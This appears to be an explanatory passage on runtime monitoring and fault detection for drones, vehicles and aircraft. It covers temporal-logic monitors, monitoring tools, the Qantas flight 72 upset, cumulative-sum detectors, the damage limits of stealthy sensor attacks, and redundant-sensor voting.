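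*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) uses three verdicts. A rule is false when nothing that happens later could satisfy it, true when nothing that happens later could violate it, and inconclusive otherwise. The rule that altitude is never negative cannot become true during a flight, because a later violation is always possible. The rule that the drone eventually lands can never become false, because the drone might still land later, so a monitor can never raise an alarm about it. Adding a 20-minute deadline would let the monitor raise an alarm if the drone had not landed by then.

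*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) shows how to calculate an interval for the final robustness while the trace is still growing and the verdict is undecided. At t = 3 s the drone's best speed margin so far is −0.4, so the final result cannot be lower. If the drone doesn't start climbing, its descent speed is at least zero and the margin is at most 1, which gives an interval from −0.4 to 1. Knowledge of the drone's physical limits can narrow the interval. If a heavy load let the motors slow the drone by only 0.3 m/s each second, the speed at t = 4 s would be at least 1.1 m/s. The upper end of the interval would then be −0.1, and because that is below zero, the alarm could sound a second earlier.

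Waiting for a deadline is acceptable only if the fallback still has time to act afterwards. When the drone misses its deadline at t = 4 s, it has sunk from 9 m to about 6 m and can easily stop. If the rule applied only below 2 m, a drone with the same speeds would hit the ground before the monitor produced a verdict. Abate and colleagues avoid this problem by running the monitor on predicted states. Their system gets the next planned commands from the main controller, simulates them and looks for a path that violates no rule and ends where the fallback can keep the system safe. If it finds none, it follows the last path that passed the check and then hands control to the fallback.

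Past-time rules need no undecided verdicts because they refer only to data that the monitor already has. They use operators such as "once", meaning at some earlier moment, and "since". In this form, the landing rule requires that if the height was below 10 m two seconds ago, the descent speed has been below 1 m/s at least once from then until now. The monitor can check this at every sample, but the alarm still comes at t = 4 s because the rule itself now includes the two-second wait. The parcel rule keeps its meaning in past-time form, and the monitor can raise the alarm immediately if the drone releases its parcel without having landed first.

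*RTAMT* (2020), which describes a tool that builds monitors from STL, distinguishes rules about the past from rules whose future intervals all have a fixed end. In both cases, the longest possible wait for a result is known in advance. The lengths of nested intervals add up, so the stricter landing rule can take three seconds to give a result.

### Checking long traces with little memory

A monitor on a drone may run for hours in a small, fixed memory, so it cannot keep the whole trace. To check the landing rule at one sample per second, it needs to store only the last three speeds and heights.

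At 1,000 samples per second, the same two-second window contains 2,001 speeds, but the monitor needs only the lowest. When a new speed arrives, the monitor deletes any earlier, higher speeds, because they will leave the window before the new one does and so can never again be the lowest. It stores and deletes each sample only once, so the average work per sample does not grow with the length of the window.

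Some rules about an entire flight need even less memory. Suppose a survey drone has to climb above 30 m at some point and then, at that moment or later, come within 5 m of its landing pad, measured horizontally. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* shows that two stored numbers are enough for a rule of this form. M is the best margin so far for the climb, and T is the best margin so far for the two events in the right order. If the new sample has margin p for the climb and q for the pad, the monitor calculates

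new T = max(T, min(q, M), min(q, p)) and new M = max(M, p)

using the old M in the first formula.

| Sample | Height | Distance to pad | p | q | M | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 25 m | −10 | −20 | −10 | −20 |
| 2 | 34 m | 20 m | 4 | −15 | 4 | −15 |
| 3 | 22 m | 3 m | −8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

At the third sample the drone reaches the pad, and M still holds the 4 m margin from the earlier climb. T becomes positive, so the drone has followed the rule with 2 m to spare. Even after a million samples, the monitor would need only two numbers.

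Memory is harder to limit when data arrive at irregular times. Schwenger gives the example of a rule that a system must grant every request within one second. An exact monitor has to store the arrival time of each open request, and any number of requests could arrive in that second. If the engineer knows that consecutive samples are at least Δ seconds apart, memory can be limited, because a window of L seconds contains at most L/Δ + 1 samples.

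RTLola instead evaluates such windows only at fixed times, which limits the memory needed but can miss violations. For example, a monitor might count the barometer's readings at the end of each second to check that 9 to 11 arrived. If three, seven, seven and three readings arrive in the four half-seconds of a two-second period, the monitor counts ten in each full second and raises no alarm, even though 14 readings arrived during the middle two half-seconds.

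Before deployment, engineers can calculate how much memory an RTLola monitor needs. RTLola divides a time window into short slices and stores one summary of the readings in each. An average over ten seconds, updated ten times a second, needs 100 slices. If each summary contains a 4-byte average and a 4-byte count, the total is 800 bytes, however many readings arrive.

### RTLola, Copilot and R2U2

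RTLola, Copilot and R2U2 are well-known tools for generating monitors. They differ in what their rules can express and in what they guarantee about the monitor.

RTLola treats each sensor as a stream of values and calculates new streams from these using arithmetic, earlier values and statistics over time windows. For example, *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) builds a monitor that checks for other aircraft that might interfere with a drone's flight path. RTLola also checks rules for errors before the flight. If a rule compares two velocity sensors that may deliver data at different times, RTLola rejects it unless the engineer states how the monitor should treat old values. Rules cannot refer to future values.

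In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues used the language RTLola to monitor unmanned aircraft at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. They checked the rules for consistency and resource use, then translated them automatically into a circuit on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure after manufacture. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) applied the older language Lola to recorded flights of up to 15 minutes. The monitor processed each recording within seconds and used less than 1.5 MB of memory. The recordings also helped the researchers find suitable thresholds.

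Copilot, which NASA uses, also calculates streams from streams. It reads the program's variables at regular steps and generates a monitor in C that runs in constant memory. Its developers have put particular effort into showing that this monitor is correct. Goodloe, in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, argues that a monitor can protect a system only if engineers can trust the monitor itself. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a way to prove that the specification and the generated C program behave in the same way at every step, which would reveal a translation mistake before the flight.

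R2U2 converts sensor readings into true-or-false statements and checks them against rules written in timed logic about the past or the future. Rozier and Schumann (2017), in *R2U2*, give the example that no dangerous command may follow a take-off command until the landing is complete. For each future-time rule, R2U2 creates two observers. One gives a final verdict as soon as the data allow. The other gives "true", "false" or "maybe" at every step, which also shows that the monitor is still running. Because the logic uses only true and false, the verdicts include no robustness value.

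R2U2 can also help identify faults. In one example, it uses six temporal rules to monitor a magnetometer, a magnetic field sensor that can fail in five ways. A Bayesian network, a model of how causes and symptoms depend on each other, then uses the results to estimate how likely each failure is.

Adding a monitor to a certified aircraft can cause problems. NASA's Swift drone already had flight certification, so R2U2 could only read from its data bus. According to *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018), the monitor used an FPGA already in the aircraft's design, so it needed no software changes or extra hardware. Engineers can also load new rules into R2U2 between missions without rebuilding the circuit. Schwenger says rebuilding usually takes more than 30 minutes for a monitor compiled directly into an FPGA circuit.

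| Tool | What rules can express | When verdicts come | Main guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTLola | Arithmetic, earlier values and statistics over windows | When data arrive or at fixed times | A memory limit known before the flight |
| Copilot | Arithmetic and logic over current and earlier values | At every sampling step | Constant memory and a proof that the C code matches the specification |
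| R2U2 | Timed logic about past and future, plus probabilities of faults | At every step, including "maybe" | A known limit on how late a verdict can come |

RTLola suits rules that need a lot of arithmetic, while R2U2 is more convenient for rules about deadlines and sequences. All three guarantees concern the monitor and don't cover mistakes in the rules, so if the engineer writes down the wrong deadline, each tool will check that one.

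### Monitoring a vehicle from its network

Car makers often buy components whose code they cannot inspect or change. *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2015), Aaron Kane's doctoral thesis, develops a monitor for systems with such components.

Kane, Philip Koopman and colleagues tested this approach on an autonomous research vehicle. Their monitor passively read the messages on the vehicle's internal network, turned them into true-or-false statements, and checked these against timed rules that could refer to future events only within a fixed time limit. The algorithm, EgMon, reports a violation as soon as the data are sufficient to establish it. If a condition must hold for five seconds and fails after one, EgMon reports the violation at one second. In logs from tests of the vehicle, it found violations of several safety requirements.

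This is good evidence that a monitor can find rule violations without seeing the code, but weaker evidence of how it would perform as a safeguard on the road, because the researchers used recorded logs. Kane's thesis also includes a real-time replay of network logs, which suggests the monitor would be fast enough, but a replay cannot test whether an alarm would come early enough for a fallback to act.

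A violation in a network log can also be a false alarm. Suppose throttle commands arrive every 10 milliseconds, but the message reporting whether automatic driving is on arrives only every 100 milliseconds. Just after the system switches on, the monitor may receive throttle commands while the latest status message still reads "off". A rule that forbids this combination would raise an alarm even though the vehicle is working correctly. Allowing the mismatch for up to 100 milliseconds removes the false alarm but also hides real faults shorter than that.

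### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth. While the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, one of its three air data units began sending intermittent false values, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigators, the ATSB. Two minutes later, the flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down.

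The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, and less than three minutes later the computers commanded a second, milder descent. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed safely.

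The A330's computers compared several sensors, unlike the original MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. Three air data units each supplied a value for the angle of attack, and the computers checked these values for consistency. They normally used the average of the first two. If either of those deviated significantly from the other two values, the computers instead used a stored value from before the deviation for 1.2 seconds.

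This worked for a single short spike, which ended before the 1.2 seconds were up. But if another spike arrived exactly when they ended, the computers used it. Suppose the true angle is 2° and the faulty unit sends 50°. During the first spike, the computers keep using 2°. When the second spike arrives 1.2 seconds later, they average 50° and 2° and get 26°. An angle that high in flight would mean the wing was stalling, so the computers lower the nose.

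Spikes could cause a descent only if they came at particular times, which explains why the aircraft flew on for two minutes after the fault began. The faulty unit sent many spikes, but the ATSB's interim findings linked only two angle-of-attack spikes to the descents. The other two air data units worked normally throughout, so the computers had the information they needed to reject the false values. The rule for bridging a short disturbance let them through anyway.

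The spikes probably arose when the unit's processor attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. For example, an altitude could reach the flight computers labeled as an angle of attack. The unit had built-in tests for almost all potential faults but not this one, and it marked the false air data as valid. Investigators never found out what triggered the fault.

The ATSB knew of only three occurrences of the fault in more than 128 million hours of operation of these units. In over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, Flight 72 was the only known case in which the flaw in the rule affected an aircraft's path. This was within the probability that certification rules allowed for an event of this severity. The designers' peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations did not reveal the flaw because they did not fully cover frequent spikes from one unit.

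Airbus first told pilots to switch off a unit that showed signs of this fault, and then changed the software. According to ATSB (2011), the new version still averages the first two angles, but it no longer uses a stored value for 1.2 seconds. It has extra checks on whether the three angles agree, and it monitors each angle for oscillation over time. If the software finds a problem, it rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight, which prevents a unit that keeps sending spikes from being used again after 1.2 seconds.

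## How can a monitor catch an error too small to cross a limit?

A rangefinder that always reads half a metre too high breaks no range or timing rule, but a monitor can detect the bias by adding up the deviations. Noise pushes a healthy sensor's readings up about as often as down, so its deviations mostly cancel out. A bias pushes every reading the same way, so the sum keeps growing and can reveal the error long before any single deviation looks suspicious.

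### Residuals from a motion model

To calculate a deviation, the monitor predicts each reading with a motion model, which applies the laws of physics to the machine's last estimated state. If the landing drone was at 10 m and sinking at 1 m/s, it should be at 9.9 m a tenth of a second later. If the rangefinder then reads 10.3 m, the deviation, or residual, is +0.4 m.

Many drones already calculate such residuals to navigate. They use a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that predicts the next reading, compares it with the actual one and corrects its estimate. The filter also tracks how uncertain its prediction is. If the prediction's error has a variance of 0.05 m² and the rangefinder's error has a variance of 0.2 m², the residual has a variance of 0.25 m², or a standard deviation σ of 0.5 m. The filter corrects its estimate by a fraction of the residual equal to the prediction's share of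 this variance, here 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. This moves the height estimate from 9.9 m to 9.98 m, and the filter makes its next prediction from there. For nonlinear motion, such as a tilting drone's, the extended Kalman filter replaces the model with a linear approximation at each step.

If the model and the noise figures are right, the residuals average zero and are independent of each other. The average of n residuals then has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single residual. With σ = 0.5 m and ten readings, this is 0.16 m. A single residual of 0.5 m is therefore ordinary, but an average of 0.5 m over ten readings is more than three standard deviations from zero.

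However, the filter's corrections can hide a bias. If the rangefinder starts to read 0.5 m too high, each correction moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the false height. The average residual shrinks from 0.5 m to 0.4 m, then 0.32 m, and is close to zero after two seconds, when the estimated height is about 0.5 m too high. The residual stays at 0.5 m only if the faulty sensor does not influence the prediction, which could come from another instrument or from a model that runs for a while without corrections.

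### The chi-squared test

A common test on a single residual r divides its square by its variance and raises an alarm if the result, r²/σ², is too large. For one sensor, this is the same as a two-sided threshold on r, since r²/σ² exceeds 9 whenever r is outside ±3σ.

The test is more useful when the monitor checks several residuals at once. If they are independent, the monitor adds up their values of r²/σ². If they are correlated, it calculates rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the vector of residuals and Σ is their covariance matrix. For a healthy system with Gaussian noise, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per residual, so engineers can look up the limit for any false-alarm rate. With three residuals, a limit of 14.2 gives the same 0.27% false-alarm rate as a 3σ limit on one residual.

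Suppose a satellite position is off by 2.5σ in each of three independent directions. No single error crosses a 3σ limit, but the sum of the squared errors, in units of σ², is 3 × 6.25 = 18.75, so the chi-squared test raises an alarm.

The test still evaluates each moment separately. Adding up its results over the last ten readings would take earlier errors into account, but squaring removes each residual's sign. Ten residuals of +0.5 m would then give the same total as five of +0.5 m and five of −0.5 m, although only the first set suggests a bias.

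### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps the sign and needs to store only one number. It starts at zero, and each new residual r(t) updates it:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.25 m, residuals of −0.3, 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 m give sums of 0, 0.65, 0.60, 1.05 and 1.20 m. This sum detects only positive biases, so the monitor runs a second sum with the signs of the residuals reversed to detect negative ones.

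The allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero while the sensor is healthy. Taking the maximum with zero stops the sum from becoming very negative during a long healthy period, which would delay the alarm for a later fault. For Gaussian noise, the best k is half the bias the engineer wants to catch quickly. A residual of more than half the bias is more likely with a biased sensor than with a healthy one, and r − k is proportional to the logarithm of this likelihood ratio. The sum therefore measures the accumulated evidence for a bias, and h sets how much evidence triggers an alarm.

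Suppose the residuals are independent and Gaussian with σ = 0.5 m, and ten arrive every second. A one-sided limit of 2 m then causes a false alarm about every 53 minutes. A cumulative sum with k = 0.25 m and h = 4.25 m has about the same false-alarm interval, so the two tests can be compared fairly. The times for the sum come from an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. The average number of readings before an alarm is about

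(e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²)

where d = (average residual − k)/σ and b = h/σ + 1.166. For a healthy sensor, d is −0.5 and the formula gives about 31,500 readings. For a bias of 0.5 m, d is +0.5 and it gives about 17.

| Constant bias in the residual | Average wait with a 2 m limit | Average wait with the cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 53 min | 53 min |
| 0.2 m | 10 min | 20 s |
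| 0.5 m | 74 s | 1.7 s |
| 1 m | 4.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 2 m | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |

With a bias of 0.5 m, the sum grows by an average of 0.25 m per reading, so it needs about 17 readings to reach 4.25 m. The simple limit catches a 2 m jump slightly sooner, so it makes sense to run both tests.

A cumulative sum can also make false alarms rarer with less added detection delay than a simple limit. Raising h by 2.5 m, to 6.75 m, increases the interval between false alarms from 53 minutes to about five days and the average delay in detecting a 0.5 m bias from 1.7 to 2.7 seconds. To get the same interval from a simple limit, the engineer would have to raise the limit to about 2.5 m, and the average delay would grow to more than an hour.

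### Correlated noise and model errors

These figures depend on independent noise and a correct model. If neighbouring residuals tend to have the same sign, a healthy sensor can produce long runs in one direction. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring residuals is 0.5 and halves with every further reading. The variance of a long sum of residuals is then about three times what it would be with independent noise. By a rough calculation, the false-alarm interval of the cumulative sum falls from 53 minutes to less than one minute. To restore the 53-minute interval, the engineer would have to make h nearly three times as large, which would increase the delay in detecting a 0.5 m bias to about five seconds. The 2 m limit would still take much longer to detect the same bias.

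Model errors are harder to deal with because they look like a bias. If the model predicts heights that are 0.3 m too low, the average residual of a healthy sensor is above k, so the sum climbs steadily and causes a false alarm about every five seconds. The 2 m limit causes one about every five minutes. Raising k above the largest expected model error stops the sum from climbing steadily, but the sum then takes much longer to catch biases smaller than k.

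Wind causes this kind of error in drones. *SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector for drones and cars built from an extended Kalman filter and cumulative sums. In a simulation, the drone's controller worked against a gust of wind. The detector's model did not include wind, so its predictions were wrong and the detector raised false alarms. Adding wind measurements to the model prevented the false alarms in the simulation, but a real drone would need an extra sensor to measure the wind.

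### How much damage can an undetected attack do?

A detector never catches an attacker who knows its alarm level and stays below it, so the usual measure, the share of attacks caught, cannot be used to compare detectors against such attacks. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) instead measure how far the attacker can push the system in a given time, and compare detectors with the same average time between false alarms.

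A cumulative sum limits this damage even though it never raises an alarm. Each update makes S(t) at least S(t−1) + r(t) − k. Adding up n updates from a starting value of zero gives

r(1) + … + r(n) ≤ n·k + S(n)

and S(n) cannot exceed h without an alarm. The residuals can therefore add up to at most n·k + h, whatever readings the attacker chooses. The most damaging attack uses up h at once, with one false reading that is h + k above the prediction, and then keeps every later reading k above it. With a simple limit L, the attacker can make every residual as large as L, so the total can reach n·L.

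In the drone's Kalman filter, each residual moves the height estimate by a fifth of its size. Over ten seconds, or 100 readings, the cumulative sum check allows the residuals to total 100 × 0.25 + 4.25 = 29.25 m, so the attacker can shift the estimate by at most 5.9 m. With the 2 m limit, the residuals can total 200 m and shift the estimate by 40 m. In a long attack, k (0.25 m) matters far more than h (4.25 m) because the attacker gains k at every reading but can use up h only once.

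The error can still grow without limit, at up to 0.5 m/s in this example. The bound keeps the drone safe only if something else ends the attack or corrects the estimate before the error becomes dangerous. The bound also covers only errors that affect the residual. Urbina and colleagues note that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can report exactly what the model predicts while driving the system into any state.

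### Experiments in water treatment

Urbina and colleagues tested these ideas on a room-sized water treatment plant. One stage adds acid, which lowers pH, when the water's pH is too high. The researchers compared each pH reading with a model's prediction and applied two tests to the residual, a simple limit and a cumulative sum, both with a false-alarm probability of 0.01. Both tests detected a faked high pH reading. The researchers then made the acid pump ignore commands to switch off while reporting that it was off, and only the cumulative sum detected this attack.

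Their cumulative sum, like the one in *SAVIOR*, adds up the size of each residual, ignoring its sign. A single sum can then detect a bias in either direction, but it is less sensitive to small biases. In the example with σ = 0.5 m, a 0.5 m bias raises the average residual by 0.5 m but raises the average size of the residuals by only 0.18 m, from 0.40 to 0.58 m.

The researchers then assumed an attacker who knew the detector and stayed below its alarm level. In one tank, the controller closes the inlet when the measured level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. The attacker makes the reported level rise more slowly than the real one, so an error of more than 0.3 m spills water. In 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, the simple limit let the attacker spill a lot of water unless it was set so low that it caused many false alarms. The cumulative sum prevented spills at a setting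 that gave a false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

This is good evidence for the cumulative sum, because the two tests used the same model and the same plant. The false-alarm interval of 170 minutes is less certain, because the researchers measured it over eight hours without attacks and so saw only about three alarms. The true interval could plausibly be anywhere between one hour and half a day.

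The cumulative sum also did better than the simple limit on data recorded at a large working water facility with more than 100 controllers, although the researchers could only calculate the effect of attacks on that data. In power grid simulations, the simple limit did better only at settings that caused a false alarm every few seconds.

Even a good test works poorly with a poor model. Below a pH of 5, the acid damages the plant's filters and pipes. When the monitor used a cumulative sum with a linear model, an attacker could push the pH below 5 undetected in less than three minutes. With the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes, because the attacker had to imitate the plant's real behaviour more closely. No model kept the pH above 5 indefinitely.

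### Experiments on drones and cars

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, applied the approach to 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, including four- and six-rotor drones and wheeled rovers. Four were real vehicles and the rest were simulated. They used 20 recorded missions to fit a linear model to each. The model predicts how the vehicle should respond to its commands, such as how far a drone should roll to one side.

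One detector averages the squared residuals over a time window and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a limit. Within a window, the model runs without corrections from the measurements, so a false reading cannot distort its prediction. When the window ends, the detector resets the average to zero and restarts the model from the measured state. For one drone, the window was 2.6 seconds.

The detector raised no false alarms in 20 new normal missions per vehicle. In another 20 missions with attacks, it caught every attack, on average within 0.2 seconds. The attacks included false sensor readings, false motor signals and altered control settings. The researchers inserted them through software because they lacked equipment such as loudspeakers that can disturb a gyroscope. The slowest detection they describe in detail took 1.1 seconds, because they had changed a control setting on a flying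 drone and the effect on its motion took time to build up.

These results show that the method catches abrupt attacks quickly, but they are weaker evidence about false alarms. With 20 clean missions, the true false-alarm rate for a particular vehicle could still be as high as one mission in seven. The researchers also assumed that the attacker lacks exact knowledge of the vehicle, its control settings or its planned manoeuvres. An attacker who knew all of these could keep every residual small enough to avoid an alarm. For one of the drones, the limit on the average squared error in the roll angle was 91, so in theory a false roll angle could stay √91 ≈ 9.5° from the prediction without causing an alarm.

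In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez and colleagues addressed this weakness by using nonlinear equations of motion and replacing the time window with a cumulative sum, which does not reset at fixed times. They tested the detector on a flight simulator, a real drone and a small autonomous car. It took 0.2 seconds to detect a false satellite position and 0.1 seconds to detect a false camera image that shifted the car's lane by half a metre. It used about 5% of the drone's processor time.

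The researchers also ran their own version of Choi and colleagues' detector. In tests on the drone, *SAVIOR* caught almost all attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%, while the older method needed a rate of about 40% to do the same. The older method had produced no false alarms in earlier tests. Its rate was probably higher this time because the new tests included weaker attacks, which it could catch only with a much lower alarm limit.

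The researchers then designed attacks to stay below each detector's alarm level. During a 20-second attack on the altitude reading, the drone with the older detector crashed without any alarm. With *SAVIOR*, its altitude changed only slightly, and it returned to the right height after the attack. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the cumulative sum, because the researchers also changed the model. The water tank experiment is better evidence of the cumulative sum's effect, since only the test differed.

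### Slow drift in recent work

An attacker can also increase a bias slowly from zero. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) argues that detectors based on residuals respond well to sudden jumps but can miss slow drift for a long time.

The drone's Kalman filter can hide a slow drift in the rangefinder because it uses the rangefinder's readings to update its prediction. Suppose the error in the measured height grows by 0.1 m/s, or 0.01 m per reading. The filter adjusts its estimate by a fifth of each residual, so the residual settles at 0.05 m, where each correction equals the drift since the last reading. Because 0.05 m is far below the allowance of 0.25 m, the cumulative sum would take about 12 minutes on average to raise an alarm, and by then the height would be wrong by about 70 m. If the prediction did not depend on the rangefinder,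 the residual would grow with the drift and the alarm would come after about five seconds.

*Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) describes a detector for drones that use a learned controller to avoid each other. The detector tracks the controller's estimates of how well its possible actions will turn out, rather than sensor readings, and calculates the probability that the pattern of these estimates has just changed. The paper reports that this method detected slow spoofing of satellite navigation signals early, while detectors based on sensor readings missed it. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes neural networks that look for gradual drift in the residuals of several sensors at once. Such a network can learn more complicated patterns than a cumulative sum can detect, but it has no simple bound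 like n·k + h on what an undetected attacker can do.

Another option is to make the controller tolerate the drift. *ARMOR* (2025) trains a drone controller to keep flying under attack and tests it with satellite position errors that grow steadily or in small steps. The controller completed more missions and drifted less than two other methods. This approach reduces the damage but raises no alarm, so a drone that relied on it alone would have no signal to switch to a fallback.

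## How does a monitor compare sensors and decide which one is wrong?

A second sensor can reveal drift that isn't apparent from the first sensor's readings alone. But two sensors rarely measure the same thing at the same moment, so the monitor has to convert their readings before comparing them. If the converted readings disagree, the monitor still has to determine which sensor is wrong.

### Making readings comparable

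The monitor must first align the readings to a common time. Suppose the landing drone descends at 3 m/s and its latest barometer reading is 0.2 seconds older than its latest laser reading. The drone descends 0.6 m in that time, so the two readings would differ by 0.6 m even if both instruments were perfect.

Davis (1987), in *An Analysis of Redundancy Management Algorithms for Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, studied this problem in a NASA helicopter control system with four computers, each running on its own clock. Without a shared clock, the four signals come from different moments and can't be compared directly. Most of the algorithms she tested therefore extended each signal's recent trend to a common time and compared the results. But this amplifies noise. Extending a straight line through the last two readings by one more interval multiplies the random error by √5, or about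 2.2.

A monitor can also leave an old reading as it is and allow for a larger error. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, represents each reading as an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working. If a reading x has a maximum error e and is t seconds old, and the quantity can change by at most r per second, the interval is

x − (e + r·t) to x + (e + r·t)

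For a drone that never climbs or sinks faster than 6 m/s, a 0.2-second delay adds 1.2 m on each side. If the monitor has an estimate of the drone's vertical speed that is accurate to within 0.5 m/s, it can correct the reading for the motion and add only 0.1 m.

The monitor also has to convert the readings to a common frame of reference. The drone's laser measures distance along the drone's axis, so if the drone tilts by 20° over flat ground, a reading of 12 m means a height of 12 × cos 20° ≈ 11.3 m. The barometer gives the height above the take-off point, and the satellite receiver gives the height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface. To compare all three, the monitor needs to know the drone's tilt and the elevation of the ground below it. If either is wrong, two working sensors can seem to disagree.

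The last step is to set the tolerance. If the laser can be wrong by 0.3 m and the barometer by 1.5 m, two working instruments can differ by up to 1.8 m. If their readings are also 0.1 seconds apart and the monitor has no measurement of the drone's speed, it has to add another 0.6 m. For independent random errors without a fixed maximum, the monitor adds the variances instead. With standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.5 m, the difference has a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 0.25) ≈ 0.51 m, and a 3σ tolerance is about 1.5 m.

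### Sensors of the same kind and of different kinds

Three identical barometers are easy to compare because their readings need almost no conversion and have similar errors. However, a change in the weather would shift all three the same way, so comparing them would not reveal it.

Sensors of different kinds are less likely to fail together, but the monitor needs a physical law or some other known relationship to compare their readings. Marzullo gives the example of using a pressure gauge as a thermometer. In a sealed vessel of fixed volume, the pressure of a gas is proportional to its absolute temperature, so the program can calculate one from the other. This works only as long as no gas leaks out. Comparing the drone's laser and barometer depends on the elevation of the ground, which is why the garden shed caused a false alarm even though both instruments worked.

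### Why identification takes a third source

Suppose one barometer reads 10 m and another reads 14 m, and a working barometer is wrong by at most 0.5 m. At least one has failed. The true height could be about 10 m, with the second barometer at fault, or about 14 m, with the first at fault. Both cases produce the same two readings, so a monitor can't identify the faulty barometer from the readings alone.

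If a third barometer reads 10.3 m and at most one of the three has failed, the second must be faulty, because otherwise both of the others would be wrong. More generally, if at most f sensors are faulty, a sensor that disagrees with at least f + 1 others must be faulty, because at least one of those others is working.

AP, Babu and John (2025), in *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection of a Control System*, used a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) to develop a voter based on this rule. A voter is an algorithm that chooses one value from several redundant sensors, and this one is for aircraft and spacecraft control. To identify large errors in every case when up to f sensors are faulty, it needs at least 2f + 1 sensors. With four sensors and two faults, two sensors could read 10 m and the other two 14 m, and the monitor could not tell which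 pair was wrong without a fifth sensor to break the tie.

Some errors can't be detected even with enough sensors. Suppose the true height is 10 m and three barometers each have a permitted error of 0.5 m. Two working barometers read 10.5 m, and a faulty one reads 11.5 m. The faulty reading is wrong by 1.5 m, three times the permitted error, but it differs from the others by only 1 m, which is within the tolerance for two working barometers. If the true height were 11 m, all three readings would be acceptable. AP and colleagues show that any error above three times the permitted error is detectable if there are enough sensors, but that smaller errors may not be.

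Their voter normally uses the same sensor in every cycle, to avoid jumps in its output. If this sensor fails the comparison, the voter repeats the last good value. If the sensor keeps failing for a set number of cycles, the voter permanently excludes it and switches to another. The flight computers on Qantas flight 72 also repeated an old value, but unlike this voter, they could output a new reading that had not passed the comparison.

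Sometimes the voter has to exclude the sensor it was using but cannot confirm that any other is working. It then marks its output "unidentifiable" and repeats the last good value for a limited time, in case a temporary fault clears. If the voter excludes sensors after p bad cycles, the repeated value is never more than 2(p − 1) cycles old while enough sensors remain. With p = 5 and ten cycles per second, this limit is 0.8 seconds. The controller receives the age and status along with the value, so it can respond to the uncertainty.

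The proof rules out mistakes in the voter's logic, but it assumes a limit on how many sensors can fail at once. If two of three sensors fail in the same way, they outvote the working one. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* points out that sensors can agree on an incorrect measurement.

### Middle-value selection

A controller can often get a usable value without knowing which sensor is faulty. Middle-value selection sorts the readings and uses the one in the middle. If three sensors give heights of 9.1, 9.4 and 30 m, the selected value is 9.4 m, while their average would be about 16 m.

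If at most one of three sensors is faulty, the middle reading is always safe to use. It comes either from a working sensor or from the faulty one when its reading lies between the other two, so its error is no larger than a working sensor could have.

This method selects a value but doesn't raise an alarm, so it needs a separate test to find the faulty sensor. Davis tested five voters in simulations with four signals and several kinds of fault. One combined middle-value selection with a test that raised an alarm only after a signal's average difference from the others had been too large for a full second. When signals drifted slowly, this voter detected only 74% of the faults, while the other four detected at least 95%. The voters that extended trends to a common time detected faults best overall, but their output was poor in heavy noise. Davis therefore suggested using trends to detect faults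 and the middle value to control the aircraft.

None of the five voters reliably detected a constant offset, partly because tests continued after the first fault. Once two of the four signals had shifted, the voter could not identify which pair was right. Davis averaged only ten simulated runs for each result, so small differences between the voters mean little.

A system with two sensors can also calculate a third value from other measurements to break a tie between them. The patent *Dual channel signal selection and fault detection system* describes this for an aircraft approaching a runway. Two channels measure the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline, and a filter calculates a third value from the previously selected position and a separate signal for the aircraft's sideways speed. The middle of the three values becomes the new position. Because the calculated value depends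 partly on earlier selections, it is not a fully independent source.

### Combining intervals

Middle-value selection treats all sensors alike, although a laser may be accurate to centimetres and a barometer only to metres. Marzullo's method accounts for this by representing each reading as an interval, which is wider for less accurate sensors. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least n − f of their intervals. The method finds the lowest and highest values that lie in at least n − f intervals, and returns the interval between them. Any sensor whose interval lies completely outside the result must be faulty.

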